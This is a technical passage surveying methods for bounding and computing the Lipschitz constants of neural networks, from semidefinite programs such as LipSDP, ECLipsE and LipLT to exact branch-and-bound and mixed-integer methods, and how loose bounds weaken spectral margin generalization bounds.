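Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues reached 500 layers by multiplying LipSDP bounds for separate blocks of layers. The result is never worse than the product of spectral norms, but each cut between blocks can loosen it. In a purely linear network with independent random layers, each multiplication inflates the bound by a factor of about 2. Splitting 100 such layers into 20 blocks takes 19 multiplications, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 2¹⁹, or 500,000, compared with about 2⁹⁹ for the full product of spectral norms.

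Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the matrix inequality instead of the network. Most entries of LipSDP's matrix are zero, because its nonzero blocks link only neighbouring layers. A small matrix with the same kind of pattern shows how this helps:

[ 1, 1, 0 ; 1, 2, 1 ; 0, 1, 1 ].

To prove that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue, we can write it as the sum of two pieces. Each piece contains the 2 × 2 block [ 1, 1 ; 1, 1 ], with zeros elsewhere. The block is in the first two rows and columns of one piece and the last two of the other, so the blocks overlap in the middle entry, where 1 + 1 gives 2. Neither piece has a negative eigenvalue, so their sum has none either.

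Conversely, if a matrix has no negative eigenvalue and its pattern of nonzero entries is chordal, a suitable split exists. A pattern is chordal if, when we draw a point for each row and a line for each nonzero entry, every loop of four or more points has a shortcut across it. LipSDP's matrix has a chordal pattern, and LipSDP requires it to have no positive eigenvalues, which is the same condition with the signs reversed. Chordal-LipSDP therefore gives exactly the same bound as LipSDP.

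The largest network that Xue and colleagues tested had 50 layers of 50 units, with random weights. For this network, Chordal-LipSDP replaces LipSDP's single constraint of 2,452 rows with 49 constraints of at most 100 rows each. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not necessarily faster for networks of 10 layers or fewer, because the solver also has to determine how to split the entries that the smaller constraints share. Computing the product of spectral norms took less than 0.1 seconds for every network.

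Xue and colleagues also report that adding multipliers for pairs of nearby units lowers the bound by at least a factor of 10. We should disregard this improvement because Pauli and colleagues' counterexample rules out these multipliers. Xue and colleagues later added a footnote saying that, in general, only the version without them gives a valid bound.

### Solving the program with gradients

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a different solver on the whole program. Xu and Sivaranjani describe this method, LipDiff, as a form of eigenvalue optimization that saves memory and works with the automatic differentiation software used to train networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* classes it as a first-order method, meaning it improves the multipliers step by step using gradients. In principle, the reformulation gives a bound as tight as the original program's.

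In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks with 80 units per layer, LipDiff returned bounds as much as 10 to 100 times higher than the product of layer norms. With 50 layers, its bounds were as much as 10⁴ to 10⁶ times higher, even though it ran on two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A solver that stops early can produce such values. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of LipSDP's matrix is still a small positive number ε when the solver stops. The squared output change is then at most γ‖d‖² plus ε times the total squared change in the input and all the hidden layers. To get a Lipschitz bound from this, we have to bound the hidden changes. If we do that with products of layer norms, even a tiny ε can add a very large amount to the bound in a deep network. Early stopping may not be what happened in these tests. The tests also came from the developers of a rival method,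 so they are weak evidence of what LipDiff could do with more careful tuning.

### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani's own method, replaces the large program with one small problem per layer. Let d be the change in the input and aₖ the resulting change in the outputs of hidden layer k. For each layer, ECLipsE finds a matrix Mₖ with only positive eigenvalues such that

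aₖᵀ Mₖ aₖ ≤ ‖d‖²

for every pair of inputs. If the input changes by a length of at most 1, this confines aₖ to an ellipsoid. The product bound only confines aₖ to a ball, so it keeps no record of which directions the earlier layers stretch.

The recursion starts from M₀ = I and computes

Mₖ = 2Λₖ − Λₖ Wₖ Mₖ₋₁⁻¹ Wₖᵀ Λₖ,

where Λₖ is a diagonal matrix of positive multipliers, one per unit. These are LipSDP's multipliers divided by γ. With n weight matrices, the final bound is

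L ≤ √‖Wₙ Mₙ₋₁⁻¹ Wₙᵀ‖.

The recursion follows from two inequalities. The first, aₖᵀΛₖ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ − aₖ) ≥ 0, comes from slope restriction. The second, 2pᵀq ≤ pᵀMp + qᵀM⁻¹q, holds for any vectors p and q and any matrix M with positive eigenvalues. With p = aₖ₋₁, q = WₖᵀΛₖaₖ and M = Mₖ₋₁, combining them gives aₖᵀMₖaₖ ≤ aₖ₋₁ᵀMₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁, which is at most ‖d‖² by the previous step.

For any given multipliers, Xu and Sivaranjani prove that these small conditions hold exactly when LipSDP's large one does. ECLipsE loses tightness only because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time. It picks the Λₖ that minimizes ‖Wₖ₊₁Mₖ⁻¹Wₖ₊₁ᵀ‖ by solving a semidefinite program the size of one layer. This accounts for the next weight matrix but not the ones after it, so a good choice for layer k + 1 can be a poor one for later layers. A network with a single hidden layer has no weight matrices beyond the next one,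 so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programming altogether. It uses one multiplier per layer, given by a formula:

Λₖ = I / ‖Wₖ Mₖ₋₁⁻¹ Wₖᵀ‖.

If s is the norm in this formula's denominator, the eigenvalues of Mₖ all lie between 1/s and 2/s. The lower limit ensures that ECLipsE-Fast's final bound never exceeds the product of spectral norms. The upper limit means that each activation layer can lower the bound by at most a factor of √2.

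Computation time grows as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast, so doubling the depth only doubles it. In the tests with 80 units per layer, ECLipsE-Fast was thousands of times faster than LipSDP-Layer, and both methods gave bounds very close to those of the corresponding LipSDP variants. On random networks with 100 layers of 80 to 160 units, ECLipsE was more accurate and efficient overall than LipSDP split into blocks, for all three block sizes Xu and Sivaranjani tried.

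Width remains a problem. Xu and Sivaranjani say their running times grow linearly with width, but they base this on layers of 20 to 100 units. In a later test with 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300, as we would expect if running time grows with the fourth power of the width. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 units.

### Better closed-form multipliers

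In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu keep the same recursion but derive four other formulas for the multipliers. The recursion gives a valid bound whenever every Mₖ has only positive eigenvalues. With Γₖ = WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ, this means that Λₖ⁻¹ − ½Γₖ must have only positive eigenvalues. All four formulas meet this condition.

- The first multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's value by a constant c between 0 and 2.
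- The second gives each unit its own multiplier, equal to c divided by the sum of the absolute values in that unit's row of Γₖ. It relies on Gershgorin's circle theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix by its row sums.
- The third rescales the rows and columns before adding them up.
- The fourth treats the diagonal of Γₖ separately and bounds only what remains by its spectral norm.

No formula is always best, so Syed and Hu recommend computing all four and keeping the smallest result. On four MNIST networks from Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, this lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bounds by 3% to 8%. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, the row-sum formula lowered the bound by 9%, from 74.57 to 67.64. These gains are small compared with overestimates of many orders of magnitude. The best c also varies between networks. Setting it to 1.3 tightened the first formula's bounds on the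 MNIST networks but loosened them on the random ones.

### Splitting each activation into two parts

LipLT takes a different approach, without searching for multipliers. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, write each activation φ as a linear part plus a remainder:

φ(z) = ½z + ψ(z).

Since the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, the slope of ψ lies between −½ and ½. For ReLU, ψ(z) is simply ½|z|. A network with two weight matrices then becomes

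W₂φ(W₁x) = ½W₂W₁x + W₂ψ(W₁x).

The first term is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is ½‖W₂W₁‖. The second term's constant is at most ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖. LipLT adds these two values to get its bound, which cannot exceed the product of norms because ‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

For plain networks this is the Combettes–Pesquet correction from the section on the causes of the overestimate, as Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues prove. LipLT's advantage is that it computes the correction quickly. If mₖ is the bound for the first k weight matrices, the bound for three is

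m₃ = ¼‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ¼‖W₃W₂‖·m₁ + ½‖W₃‖·m₂,

and longer networks follow the same pattern. With 50 weight matrices, LipLT needs 1,275 norms, whereas the expanded sum has about 6 × 10¹⁴ terms. Xue and colleagues ran the Combettes–Pesquet method only on networks of up to 25 layers because its running time grows exponentially with depth.

The table compares these methods on four small networks from the earlier sections. The row-sum column uses Syed and Hu's second formula with c = 1.

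| Network | Product | LipLT | ECLipsE-Fast | Row sums | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂), unequal biases | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂) | 2.83 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| diag(10, 1), then diag(1, 10) | 100 | 55 | 70.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Two opposite shears with ReLU between | 102 | 51.5 | 72.1 | 24.7 | 10.05 |

LipLT does well in the first network because W₂W₁ is 0 there, which makes the linear part vanish. The row-sum formula does well in the third because it gives every unit its own multiplier, which corrects the bad scaling.

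### Convolutions, residual blocks and pooling

ECLipsE can in principle handle a convolution written out as a full matrix, but for a layer that outputs 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, Mₖ has 65,536 rows and takes 34 gigabytes to store. LipLT needs only the norms of products such as W₃W₂W₁, which power iteration can estimate without writing out a matrix. LipLT treats batch normalization as another linear layer.

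LipLT also handles residual blocks of the form x + Gφ(Wx). The usual bound for such a block is 1 + ‖G‖·‖W‖, and LipLT's is

‖I + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖.

If a block has a square W that preserves length and G = −Wᵀ, its usual bound is 2. LipLT gives ½ + ½ = 1 because GW = −I, and this is the exact constant if the biases are zero. For sixteen such blocks in a row, the usual bounds multiply to 65,536 and LipLT's to 1. If G were +Wᵀ, LipLT would also give 2, so the improvement depends on the branch partly cancelling its input.

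Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues tested LipLT on convolutional networks. Its bound for the whole network was 6.6 times lower than the product on MNIST, 6.0 times lower on CIFAR-10 and 34 times lower on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They had trained these networks with LipLT's bound in the loss, so the ratios may differ in ordinarily trained networks.

LipLT does not cover max-pooling layers. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer developed semidefinite methods for one-dimensional convolutional networks in 2023 and for more general architectures in 2024. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the 2023 method gives each layer its own matrix inequality by using dissipativity, a property from control theory that limits how much a system can amplify its input.

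### How far the methods reach

The figures below come from the papers' own tests, with two exceptions. ECLipsE's ratio and time come from Kuang and colleagues' MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, and LipDiff's figures come from Xu and Sivaranjani.

| Method | Largest network tested | Bound ÷ product | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron in blocks | 500 layers of 100 units | at most 1 | 708 seconds |
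| Chordal-LipSDP | 50 layers of 50 units | same as LipSDP | faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers |
| LipDiff | 50 layers of up to 100 units | up to 10⁴–10⁶ | grows with depth |
| ECLipsE | 100 layers of up to 160 units | 0.67 | 286 seconds |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 units | at most 1 | 15.63 seconds |
| Syed and Hu's bounds | 100 layers of 160 units | up to 9% below ECLipsE-Fast | similar to ECLipsE-Fast |
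| LipLT | 8 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 0.03 | close to the product's on a graphics processor |

None of the papers that introduced Chordal-LipSDP, ECLipsE, LipLT, or Syed and Hu's bounds reports a global bound for an ordinarily trained ImageNet-scale network. Kuang and colleagues still made their comparison on the small MNIST classifier in 2026.

The fastest methods could not close a gap as large as the one Khromov and Singh measured for ResNet50. In a plain network, LipLT can lower the product by at most a factor of 2 per activation layer. The same limit applies to ECLipsE's recursion with any single multiplier per layer, because Mₖ has only positive eigenvalues if that multiplier is below 2/‖Γₖ‖. A plain stack of 50 weight layers has 49 activation layers, so these methods could remove a factor of at most 2⁴⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. If the product were 10⁴⁰ times too large,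 the bound would still be about 10²⁵ times too large. This is only a rough guide for ResNet50 because it has residual blocks.

Methods with a separate multiplier for each unit don't have this limit, but they need far more memory. ResNet50's first convolution outputs 802,816 numbers, and a full matrix Mₖ with that many rows and columns would take about 5 terabytes. Syed and Hu's row-sum formula avoids semidefinite programming, but it still requires summing the absolute values of all the entries in a matrix that large.

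## Exact values and local bounds

Scaman and Virmaux's proof that the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute needs only one hidden layer and one output. Take n ReLU units without biases and add up their outputs:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + ⋯ + ReLU(wₙ·x).

The gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors of the open units. If the vectors are linearly independent, every combination of open and shut gates occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector we can make by adding up some of the w's. With σ for the list of gates, the squared length is

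‖σ₁w₁ + ⋯ + σₙwₙ‖² = σᵀHσ,

where H contains the inner products of the weight vectors. This is a convex quadratic function on a cube, because each gate lies between 0 and 1, and finding its maximum is a known NP-hard problem. Scaman and Virmaux show how to turn any such problem into a network, so a fast method for Lipschitz constants would solve it too.

The Lipschitz constant can still be approximated here. Every gate setting occurs, so Wang, Prakriya and Jha's guarantee for one hidden layer applies to the true constant, and LipSDP overestimates it by at most 25%.

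With a second hidden layer, even a good approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove this in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* for two other measures of an input change, the largest absolute value of any entry (the maximum norm) and the sum of the entries' absolute values (the sum norm). For a network with one output, the constant in the maximum norm is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and in the sum norm it is the largest absolute value of any single entry.

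Their proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them, and finding the largest one is among the hardest problems to approximate. The network has one input per vertex, and its first hidden layer limits each input to between −1 and 1. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex, which is active only when that vertex's input is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1. Two neighbours can't both meet this condition, so the active units always correspond to an independent set. Each active unit adds 1 to the sum of the absolute slopes, so the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm equals the size of the largest independent set. A small change to the network gives the same result for the sum norm.

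Jordan and Dimakis assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee an answer within a factor of d¹⁻ᶜ of the true constant, for any c above 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The guaranteed error of any fast method must therefore grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. This result covers the worst case, and the proof uses artificial networks, so a trained network's constant could be much easier to approximate.

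Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, ask whether the problem is easier when there are few inputs. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ weight matrices and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, each with a single Jacobian. We can list the regions layer by layer, using each layer's units to divide the regions left by earlier layers, and then take the largest Jacobian norm. For two inputs, four weight matrices and 20 units per layer, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 20⁶, or 64 million, and each further input multiplies it by 8,000.

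Froese and colleagues prove that this simple method is essentially the best possible. Under the same hypothesis, the running time of any exact algorithm for networks of a fixed depth must include the width raised to a power that depends on the number of inputs. They also extend Scaman and Virmaux's hardness result from Euclidean distance to a family of norms that includes the maximum and sum norms. For networks with three or more weight matrices, approximation is also hard for every norm in this family.

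Networks that are convex by construction, such as the sum of ReLU units above, are an exception when distance is measured in the sum norm. Froese and colleagues can compute their constant in polynomial time. One entry of the gradient of the ReLU sum is largest when the units with a positive weight on that input are active and the rest are inactive, and it is most negative when the reverse holds. The choice of norm matters, because computing the same network's constant in Euclidean distance is NP-hard.

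### Small regions fix many gates

A ReLU unit's gate depends on the sign of the value that enters it, which may not change over a small ball of inputs. If the gate stays shut throughout the ball, the unit contributes nothing, so we can delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. A unit whose gate stays open is linear, so if a whole layer stays open, we can multiply the matrices on either side of it and take one norm instead of two.

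The following network has two inputs and three units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 5) + ReLU(2x₂ − 4) + ReLU(2x₁ − 2).

In a Euclidean ball of radius r around the origin, the values entering the three units lie within r of 5, within 2r of −4 and within 2r of −2. The third unit therefore can't open until r exceeds 1, and the second can't open until r exceeds 2. The table compares the product of the norms after we delete the shut units, the largest gradient length if the remaining gates are free, and the true local constant.

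| Radius | Product of norms | Free gates | True local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 3.16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 to 2.24 | 3.87 | 3.61 | 3 |
| above 2.24 | 3.87 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

For r up to 1, only the first unit is open, and even the product is exact. For r between 2 and √5 (about 2.24), each of the other two units can open somewhere in the ball, but they can't open together, because that requires x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 2, which is more than √5 from the origin. The free-gate value is 20% too high here because it checks each gate separately.

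The biases determine how large a ball can be before a gate changes, but the global product and LipSDP don't use them. A local bound can therefore be much tighter than any bound computed from the weights alone.

### Bounding the Jacobian with intervals

In a deep network, we need a way to find out which gates can change. Interval propagation does this by tracking a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. Jordan and Dimakis show that it reproduces Fast-Lip, a method that Weng and colleagues published in 2018. It works as follows:

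- Suppose each input to a layer lies within rᵢ of a centre cᵢ. The values after the linear step then have centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with its signs removed.
- If a unit's lower limit is above 0, its gate is 1. If its upper limit is below 0, its gate is 0. Otherwise the gate is undecided.
- For an undecided ReLU unit, the output lies between 0 and the upper limit. These limits go on to the next layer, and the first two steps repeat.
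- After the last layer, we compute the gradient backwards from the output with the same arithmetic. At an undecided gate, we widen the interval to include 0.
- This gives an interval for every entry of the gradient. We take the largest absolute value in each interval and compute the norm of the resulting list.

The whole calculation takes about as much work as one forward and one backward pass. The last step works for any common norm, so the same intervals give a bound in the Euclidean, maximum or sum norm.

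Interval bounds become loose because they omit the relationships between values. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(x + 2), another computes ReLU(x + 1), and a third unit in the next layer receives their difference. For x between −r and r, with r at most 1, the difference is always 1, so the third unit is always active. But treating the two intervals separately allows any difference from 1 − 2r to 1 + 2r. When r exceeds 0.5, this range includes negative values, so the bounds no longer show that the third unit is always active.

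The error grows with depth. For a layer with 100 inputs and He initialization, the absolute weights into one unit add up to about 11.3. If half the units in the previous layer are shut, each layer makes the intervals about 5.6 times as wide, although a typical small change keeps its length. Four such layers widen the intervals about 1,000 times, so an uncertainty of 0.001 becomes about 1, roughly as large as the values themselves, and most gates are undecided.

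When gates are undecided, the interval bound can be looser than the product of spectral norms. For example, suppose a network has 64 inputs, 64 ReLU units and no biases. Its first weight matrix has entries of 1 and −1, orthogonal rows and a first column of ones, and all its outgoing weights are 1. Both weight matrices have norm 8, so the product bound is 64. This bound is exact because some input opens all the gates, and the gradient there is (64, 0, …, 0). On any ball around the origin, every gate is undecided, so the interval for the first entry of the gradient is 0 to 64 and the interval for each of the other 63 entries is −32 to 32. The resulting bound is about 262, roughly four times the product. On a small enough ball around an input where no unit receives exactly 0, all the gates are fixed and the interval bound is exact for that ball.

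According to Xu and Sivaranjani, a later method, RecurJac (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), bounds the Jacobian more tightly by analysing how the activation functions compose. They also list Shi and colleagues' 2022 method among the scalable approaches based on bound propagation. It applies to the maximum norm and can be combined with branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller parts.

### Slope ranges in the semidefinite program

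LipSDP assumes that every unit's slope lies between 0 and 1. Many units have a much narrower range over a small region, so Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local gives each unit its own slope limits, α and β. These enter the inequality (a − αv)(βv − a) ≥ 0, where v is the change in the unit's input and a is the change in its output. If a ReLU stays active throughout the region, both limits are 1 and the inequality becomes −(a − v)² ≥ 0, which forces a to equal v. If it stays inactive, both limits are 0 and a must be 0. Only units that may switch within the region keep the full range from 0 to 1. If no unit can switch, the network is linear on the region and the semidefinite program's optimum is the exact Jacobian norm.

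The method also helps with smooth activations, which have no gates to fix. The slope of tanh falls from 0.42 at an input of 1 to 0.07 at an input of 2. If every input to a tanh layer stays between 1 and 2, the layer shrinks any change in those inputs to at most 42% of its length, whereas the global bound allows for no shrinking.

Xu and Sivaranjani find the slope ranges layer by layer. At each layer, they use the earlier layers to limit how far each unit's input can move within the ball, and this limit determines the unit's slope range. A matrix then carries the result to the next layer, much as in the global version of ECLipsE. That version couldn't use the new ranges directly because it required a lower slope limit of 0.

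Local ranges can tighten the bound for the identity network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for which global LipSDP gives 2. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, and the program with local ranges returns the true value, 1. For any interval with 0 inside it, the ranges don't determine whether either unit is active, and the bound is 2 again. As the region grows, a program with these ranges reduces to global LipSDP, so its bound can never exceed the product of spectral norms, whereas the bound from interval propagation can.

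Xu and Sivaranjani report that their method gives significantly tighter bounds than global methods and runs several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite programs. Its running time grows linearly with depth. On very small balls, their bounds approached the Jacobian norm at the centre, as expected when nearly all the slopes are fixed. They also derive a version with closed-form multipliers, which avoids semidefinite programming and still gives tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

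### Computing the exact constant

Branch and bound turns local upper bounds into an exact value. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) applies it to ReLU networks. The method starts with an upper bound for the whole region, then picks a unit with an undecided gate and splits the region into the part where the gate is open and the part where it is shut. Each part has fewer undecided gates and so usually a smaller upper bound. The method keeps splitting the part with the largest upper bound. When a part has no undecided gates left, its Jacobian is constant and we can compute the norm exactly. If no other part has a larger upper bound, this norm is the Lipschitz constant on the whole region.

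For the identity network, the search needs only one split, at x = 0. On each side one unit is open and the other shut, so the slope is exactly 1 everywhere. In the worst case, though, the search has to go through every gate setting, and a network with 60 hidden units has about 10¹⁸ of them. Bhowmick and colleagues consider the exact constant of a large network almost infeasible to compute. But the search gives a valid upper bound whenever we stop it, and it works in any of the usual norms, including the Euclidean norm.

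*ExLipBaB* (2026) extends the approach to other piecewise linear activations such as GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within groups (MaxMin is the version with groups of two). It can also compute the exact global constant by starting from the whole input space. Its experiments include small networks trained to reproduce the absolute value function.

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP hands the search to a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each gate is a variable g that must be 0 or 1. If interval propagation has shown that the value z entering the unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two linear inequalities link the gate to the sign of z:

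l(1 − g) ≤ z ≤ u·g.

z can't be negative when g is 1 or positive when g is 0. To calculate the gradient, the program also has to multiply gates by values from the backward pass. Four more linear inequalities represent each product exactly. The sum and maximum norms fit this scheme because they are piecewise linear. The Euclidean norm is not, so LipMIP gives exact constants only for the first two.

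Jordan and Dimakis's theorem requires the network to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as several units switching at the same point when the input is one-dimensional. Almost all networks meet this condition, but the identity network without biases does not, so the program returns 2, as the polynomial method did.

The largest image network Jordan and Dimakis tested had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and it distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds for a region around one input. On random networks with three layers of 16 units or fewer, an exact answer took 363 seconds on average, and stopping early with an answer guaranteed to within 10% took 356. Accepting a much looser guarantee cut the time to 133 seconds, but the bound was then 92% too high. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to scale to large image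 classifiers and recommend it as a benchmark for faster methods.

### Extrapolating from sampled gradients

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues also published in 2018, estimates the local Lipschitz constant from samples. It draws batches of random inputs from the region, computes the gradient norm at each input and records the largest norm in each batch. Jordan and Dimakis used 500 batches of 1,024 inputs in their tests. CLEVER then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, the shape that extreme value theory predicts for the maxima of many quantities with an upper limit. It uses the upper end point of the fitted distribution as its estimate.

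CLEVER's estimate can be too low as well as too high, so it is not a guaranteed bound. Random samples can miss a steep but narrow part of the region, as in the earlier network of 100 alternating units with slightly unequal biases. If the biases differ by a billionth, the slope is −50 on an interval a billionth wide and 0 everywhere else. For x between −10 and 10, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands in the steep part is about 1 in 40,000. If none does, every sampled gradient is 0, and fitting a curve to them cannot recover the true maximum of 50.

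ReLU networks also fit the theory poorly. The reverse Weibull limit describes quantities that approach their maximum continuously, but a ReLU network has only finitely many different gradients, so its gradient norm takes finitely many values. If every batch is large enough to include a point from the steepest linear piece, all 500 maxima are equal and a reverse Weibull distribution can't be fitted to them.

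### Errors measured against the exact value

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of the other methods on two kinds of trained networks, with all constants in the maximum norm. For the networks trained on ones and sevens, the region was a cube in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The other networks had ten inputs and were trained on synthetic data, and their region was the whole unit cube. The table gives the average error relative to the exact local constant, and the time in seconds. "Linear relaxation" is LipMIP with gates that can take any value between 0 and 1.

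| Method | Digits: error | Digits: time | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random inputs | −42% | 0.33 | −33% | 0.30 |
| CLEVER | −37% | 20.6 | +28% | 1.8 |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69.2 | 0 | 38.8 |
| Linear relaxation | +39% | 0.23 | +362% | 0.03 |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 | +388% | 0.001 |
| LipSDP-Network | +114% | 20.6 | +39% | 2.7 |
| SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 | +99% | 0.02 |
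| Product | +213% | under 0.001 | +997% | under 0.001 |

For the digit networks, the product was about 3.1 times the exact local constant, and the largest sampled gradient norm was 58% of that constant. Dividing the product by the sampled value would have given an overestimation factor of about 5.4 instead of 3.1. Sampling gave a reasonable estimate here, but these networks had only 60 hidden units.

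CLEVER took about 60 times as long as plain sampling on the digits and was only slightly more accurate. Its estimate was too low on one task and too high on the other, so no simple correction would fix the error.

Fast-Lip was more accurate than LipSDP on the small regions and much less accurate on the whole unit cube, which agrees with what we know about intervals. But the two columns involve different networks, and Jordan and Dimakis used the Network variant of LipSDP, which Pauli and colleagues later showed to be invalid. The tests also compare LipSDP, SeqLip and the product, which are global bounds, with a local constant.

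These three methods also start from Euclidean distance, and Jordan and Dimakis converted their results to the maximum norm by multiplying by the square root of the number of inputs. The conversion is correct because a change of at most 0.1 in each of 784 pixels can have a Euclidean length of up to 2.8, or 28 times 0.1. However, it can inflate the results by a factor of up to 28 for the digits and only 3.2 for the synthetic data, so it may account for part of the error.

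A further test measured input changes by the sum norm. LipSDP's bound came out 16,147% too high, or about 162 times the exact value, but this included a mistaken conversion factor of 28. No entry of a gradient is larger than the gradient's Euclidean length, so a Euclidean bound is already valid for the sum norm. Without the factor, LipSDP's bound would have been about 5.8 times the exact value.

Jordan and Dimakis also used LipMIP to compute the exact constant for networks of increasing width, each with two inputs and two hidden layers and trained on the same data. The exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the absolute errors of the fast methods kept growing.

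## What the loose product does to spectral margin bounds

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error rate on new data, calculated from its training results. Spectral margin bounds include the product of the layers' spectral norms, so overestimating the Lipschitz constant weakens the guarantee in proportion. LipSDP and the exact methods give smaller constants, but we can't substitute them for the product because the proofs have to cover many networks besides the trained one.

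Take a ReLU network without biases, with n weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ and at most h units in any layer. We train it on m examples, the longest of which has length B, and choose a margin γ. Both of the bounds below have the form

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + penalty.

Spectral margin bounds hold with high probability over the choice of training examples, and for all weights at once. A larger margin γ lowers the penalty but raises the first term. No error rate exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous, meaning true but useless.

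### Two bounds and the product inside them

The penalty in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* is, up to a constant, logarithms and a small term that doesn't depend on the weights,

B/(γ√m) · ‖W₁‖⋯‖Wₙ‖ · (Σ (‖Wₖ − Mₖ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wₖ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ here is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the matrix's rows, with one row per unit. Mₖ is a reference matrix that we must fix before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero for AlexNet and the identity for residual networks.

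The product of spectral norms enters the bound when the proof builds a finite list of networks such that every network with the given norms behaves almost like one on the list. The proof does this by replacing one weight matrix at a time. The error from replacing Wₖ is proportional to the size of layer k's input, which is at most B times the product of the earlier layers' norms. The later layers multiply that error by at most the product of their own norms. Together, these two products include every layer's norm except ‖Wₖ‖, which is why ‖Wₖ‖ appears in the denominator of layer k's term.

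*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) reaches a similar result by adding random noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of the noisy network using a divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of noisy weights is from one fixed before training. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so the bound is tighter when the network can tolerate more noise.

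To transfer the result to the original network, Neyshabur and colleagues require that the noise, with probability at least one half, changes every score by less than γ/4 on every allowed input. They prove that adding matrices U₁, …, Uₙ to the weights changes the output by at most

e · B · ‖W₁‖⋯‖Wₙ‖ · Σ ‖Uₖ‖/‖Wₖ‖,

provided that no ‖Uₖ‖ exceeds ‖Wₖ‖/n. If the product is 1,000 times larger, this formula allows only a thousandth of the noise, and the divergence becomes a million times larger. Since the penalty depends on the square root of the divergence, it grows by a factor of 1,000. Up to a constant and logarithms, it is

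B/(γ√m) · ‖W₁‖⋯‖Wₙ‖ · n√h · √(Σ ‖Wₖ‖²_F / ‖Wₖ‖²),

where ‖Wₖ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Bartlett and colleagues show that this never improves on their own bound.

### How much data the overestimate costs

Both penalties shrink as 1/√m, so if the product is 1,000 times the true Lipschitz constant, we need a million times as much data to get the penalty that the true constant would give in the same formula.

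We can also work out how loose the product can be before the bound becomes vacuous. Without biases, the network maps 0 to 0, so an input of length at most B gives an output of length at most L·B and a margin of at most √2·L·B. If γ is above that, the first term of the bound is 1, so the bound is vacuous. Otherwise B/γ is at least 1/(√2·L), so B/γ times the product is at least the overestimation factor divided by √2.

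The remaining factor in Bartlett and colleagues' penalty is at least n^(3/2) when the reference matrices are zero, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the penalty can therefore be below 1 only if the overestimation factor is below

√2 · √m / n^(3/2).

For 50 weight matrices and the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, this limit is about 4.4. Khromov and Singh report a gap of 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, which roughly indicates how far deep networks are from the limit, although ResNet50 isn't a plain stack of layers.

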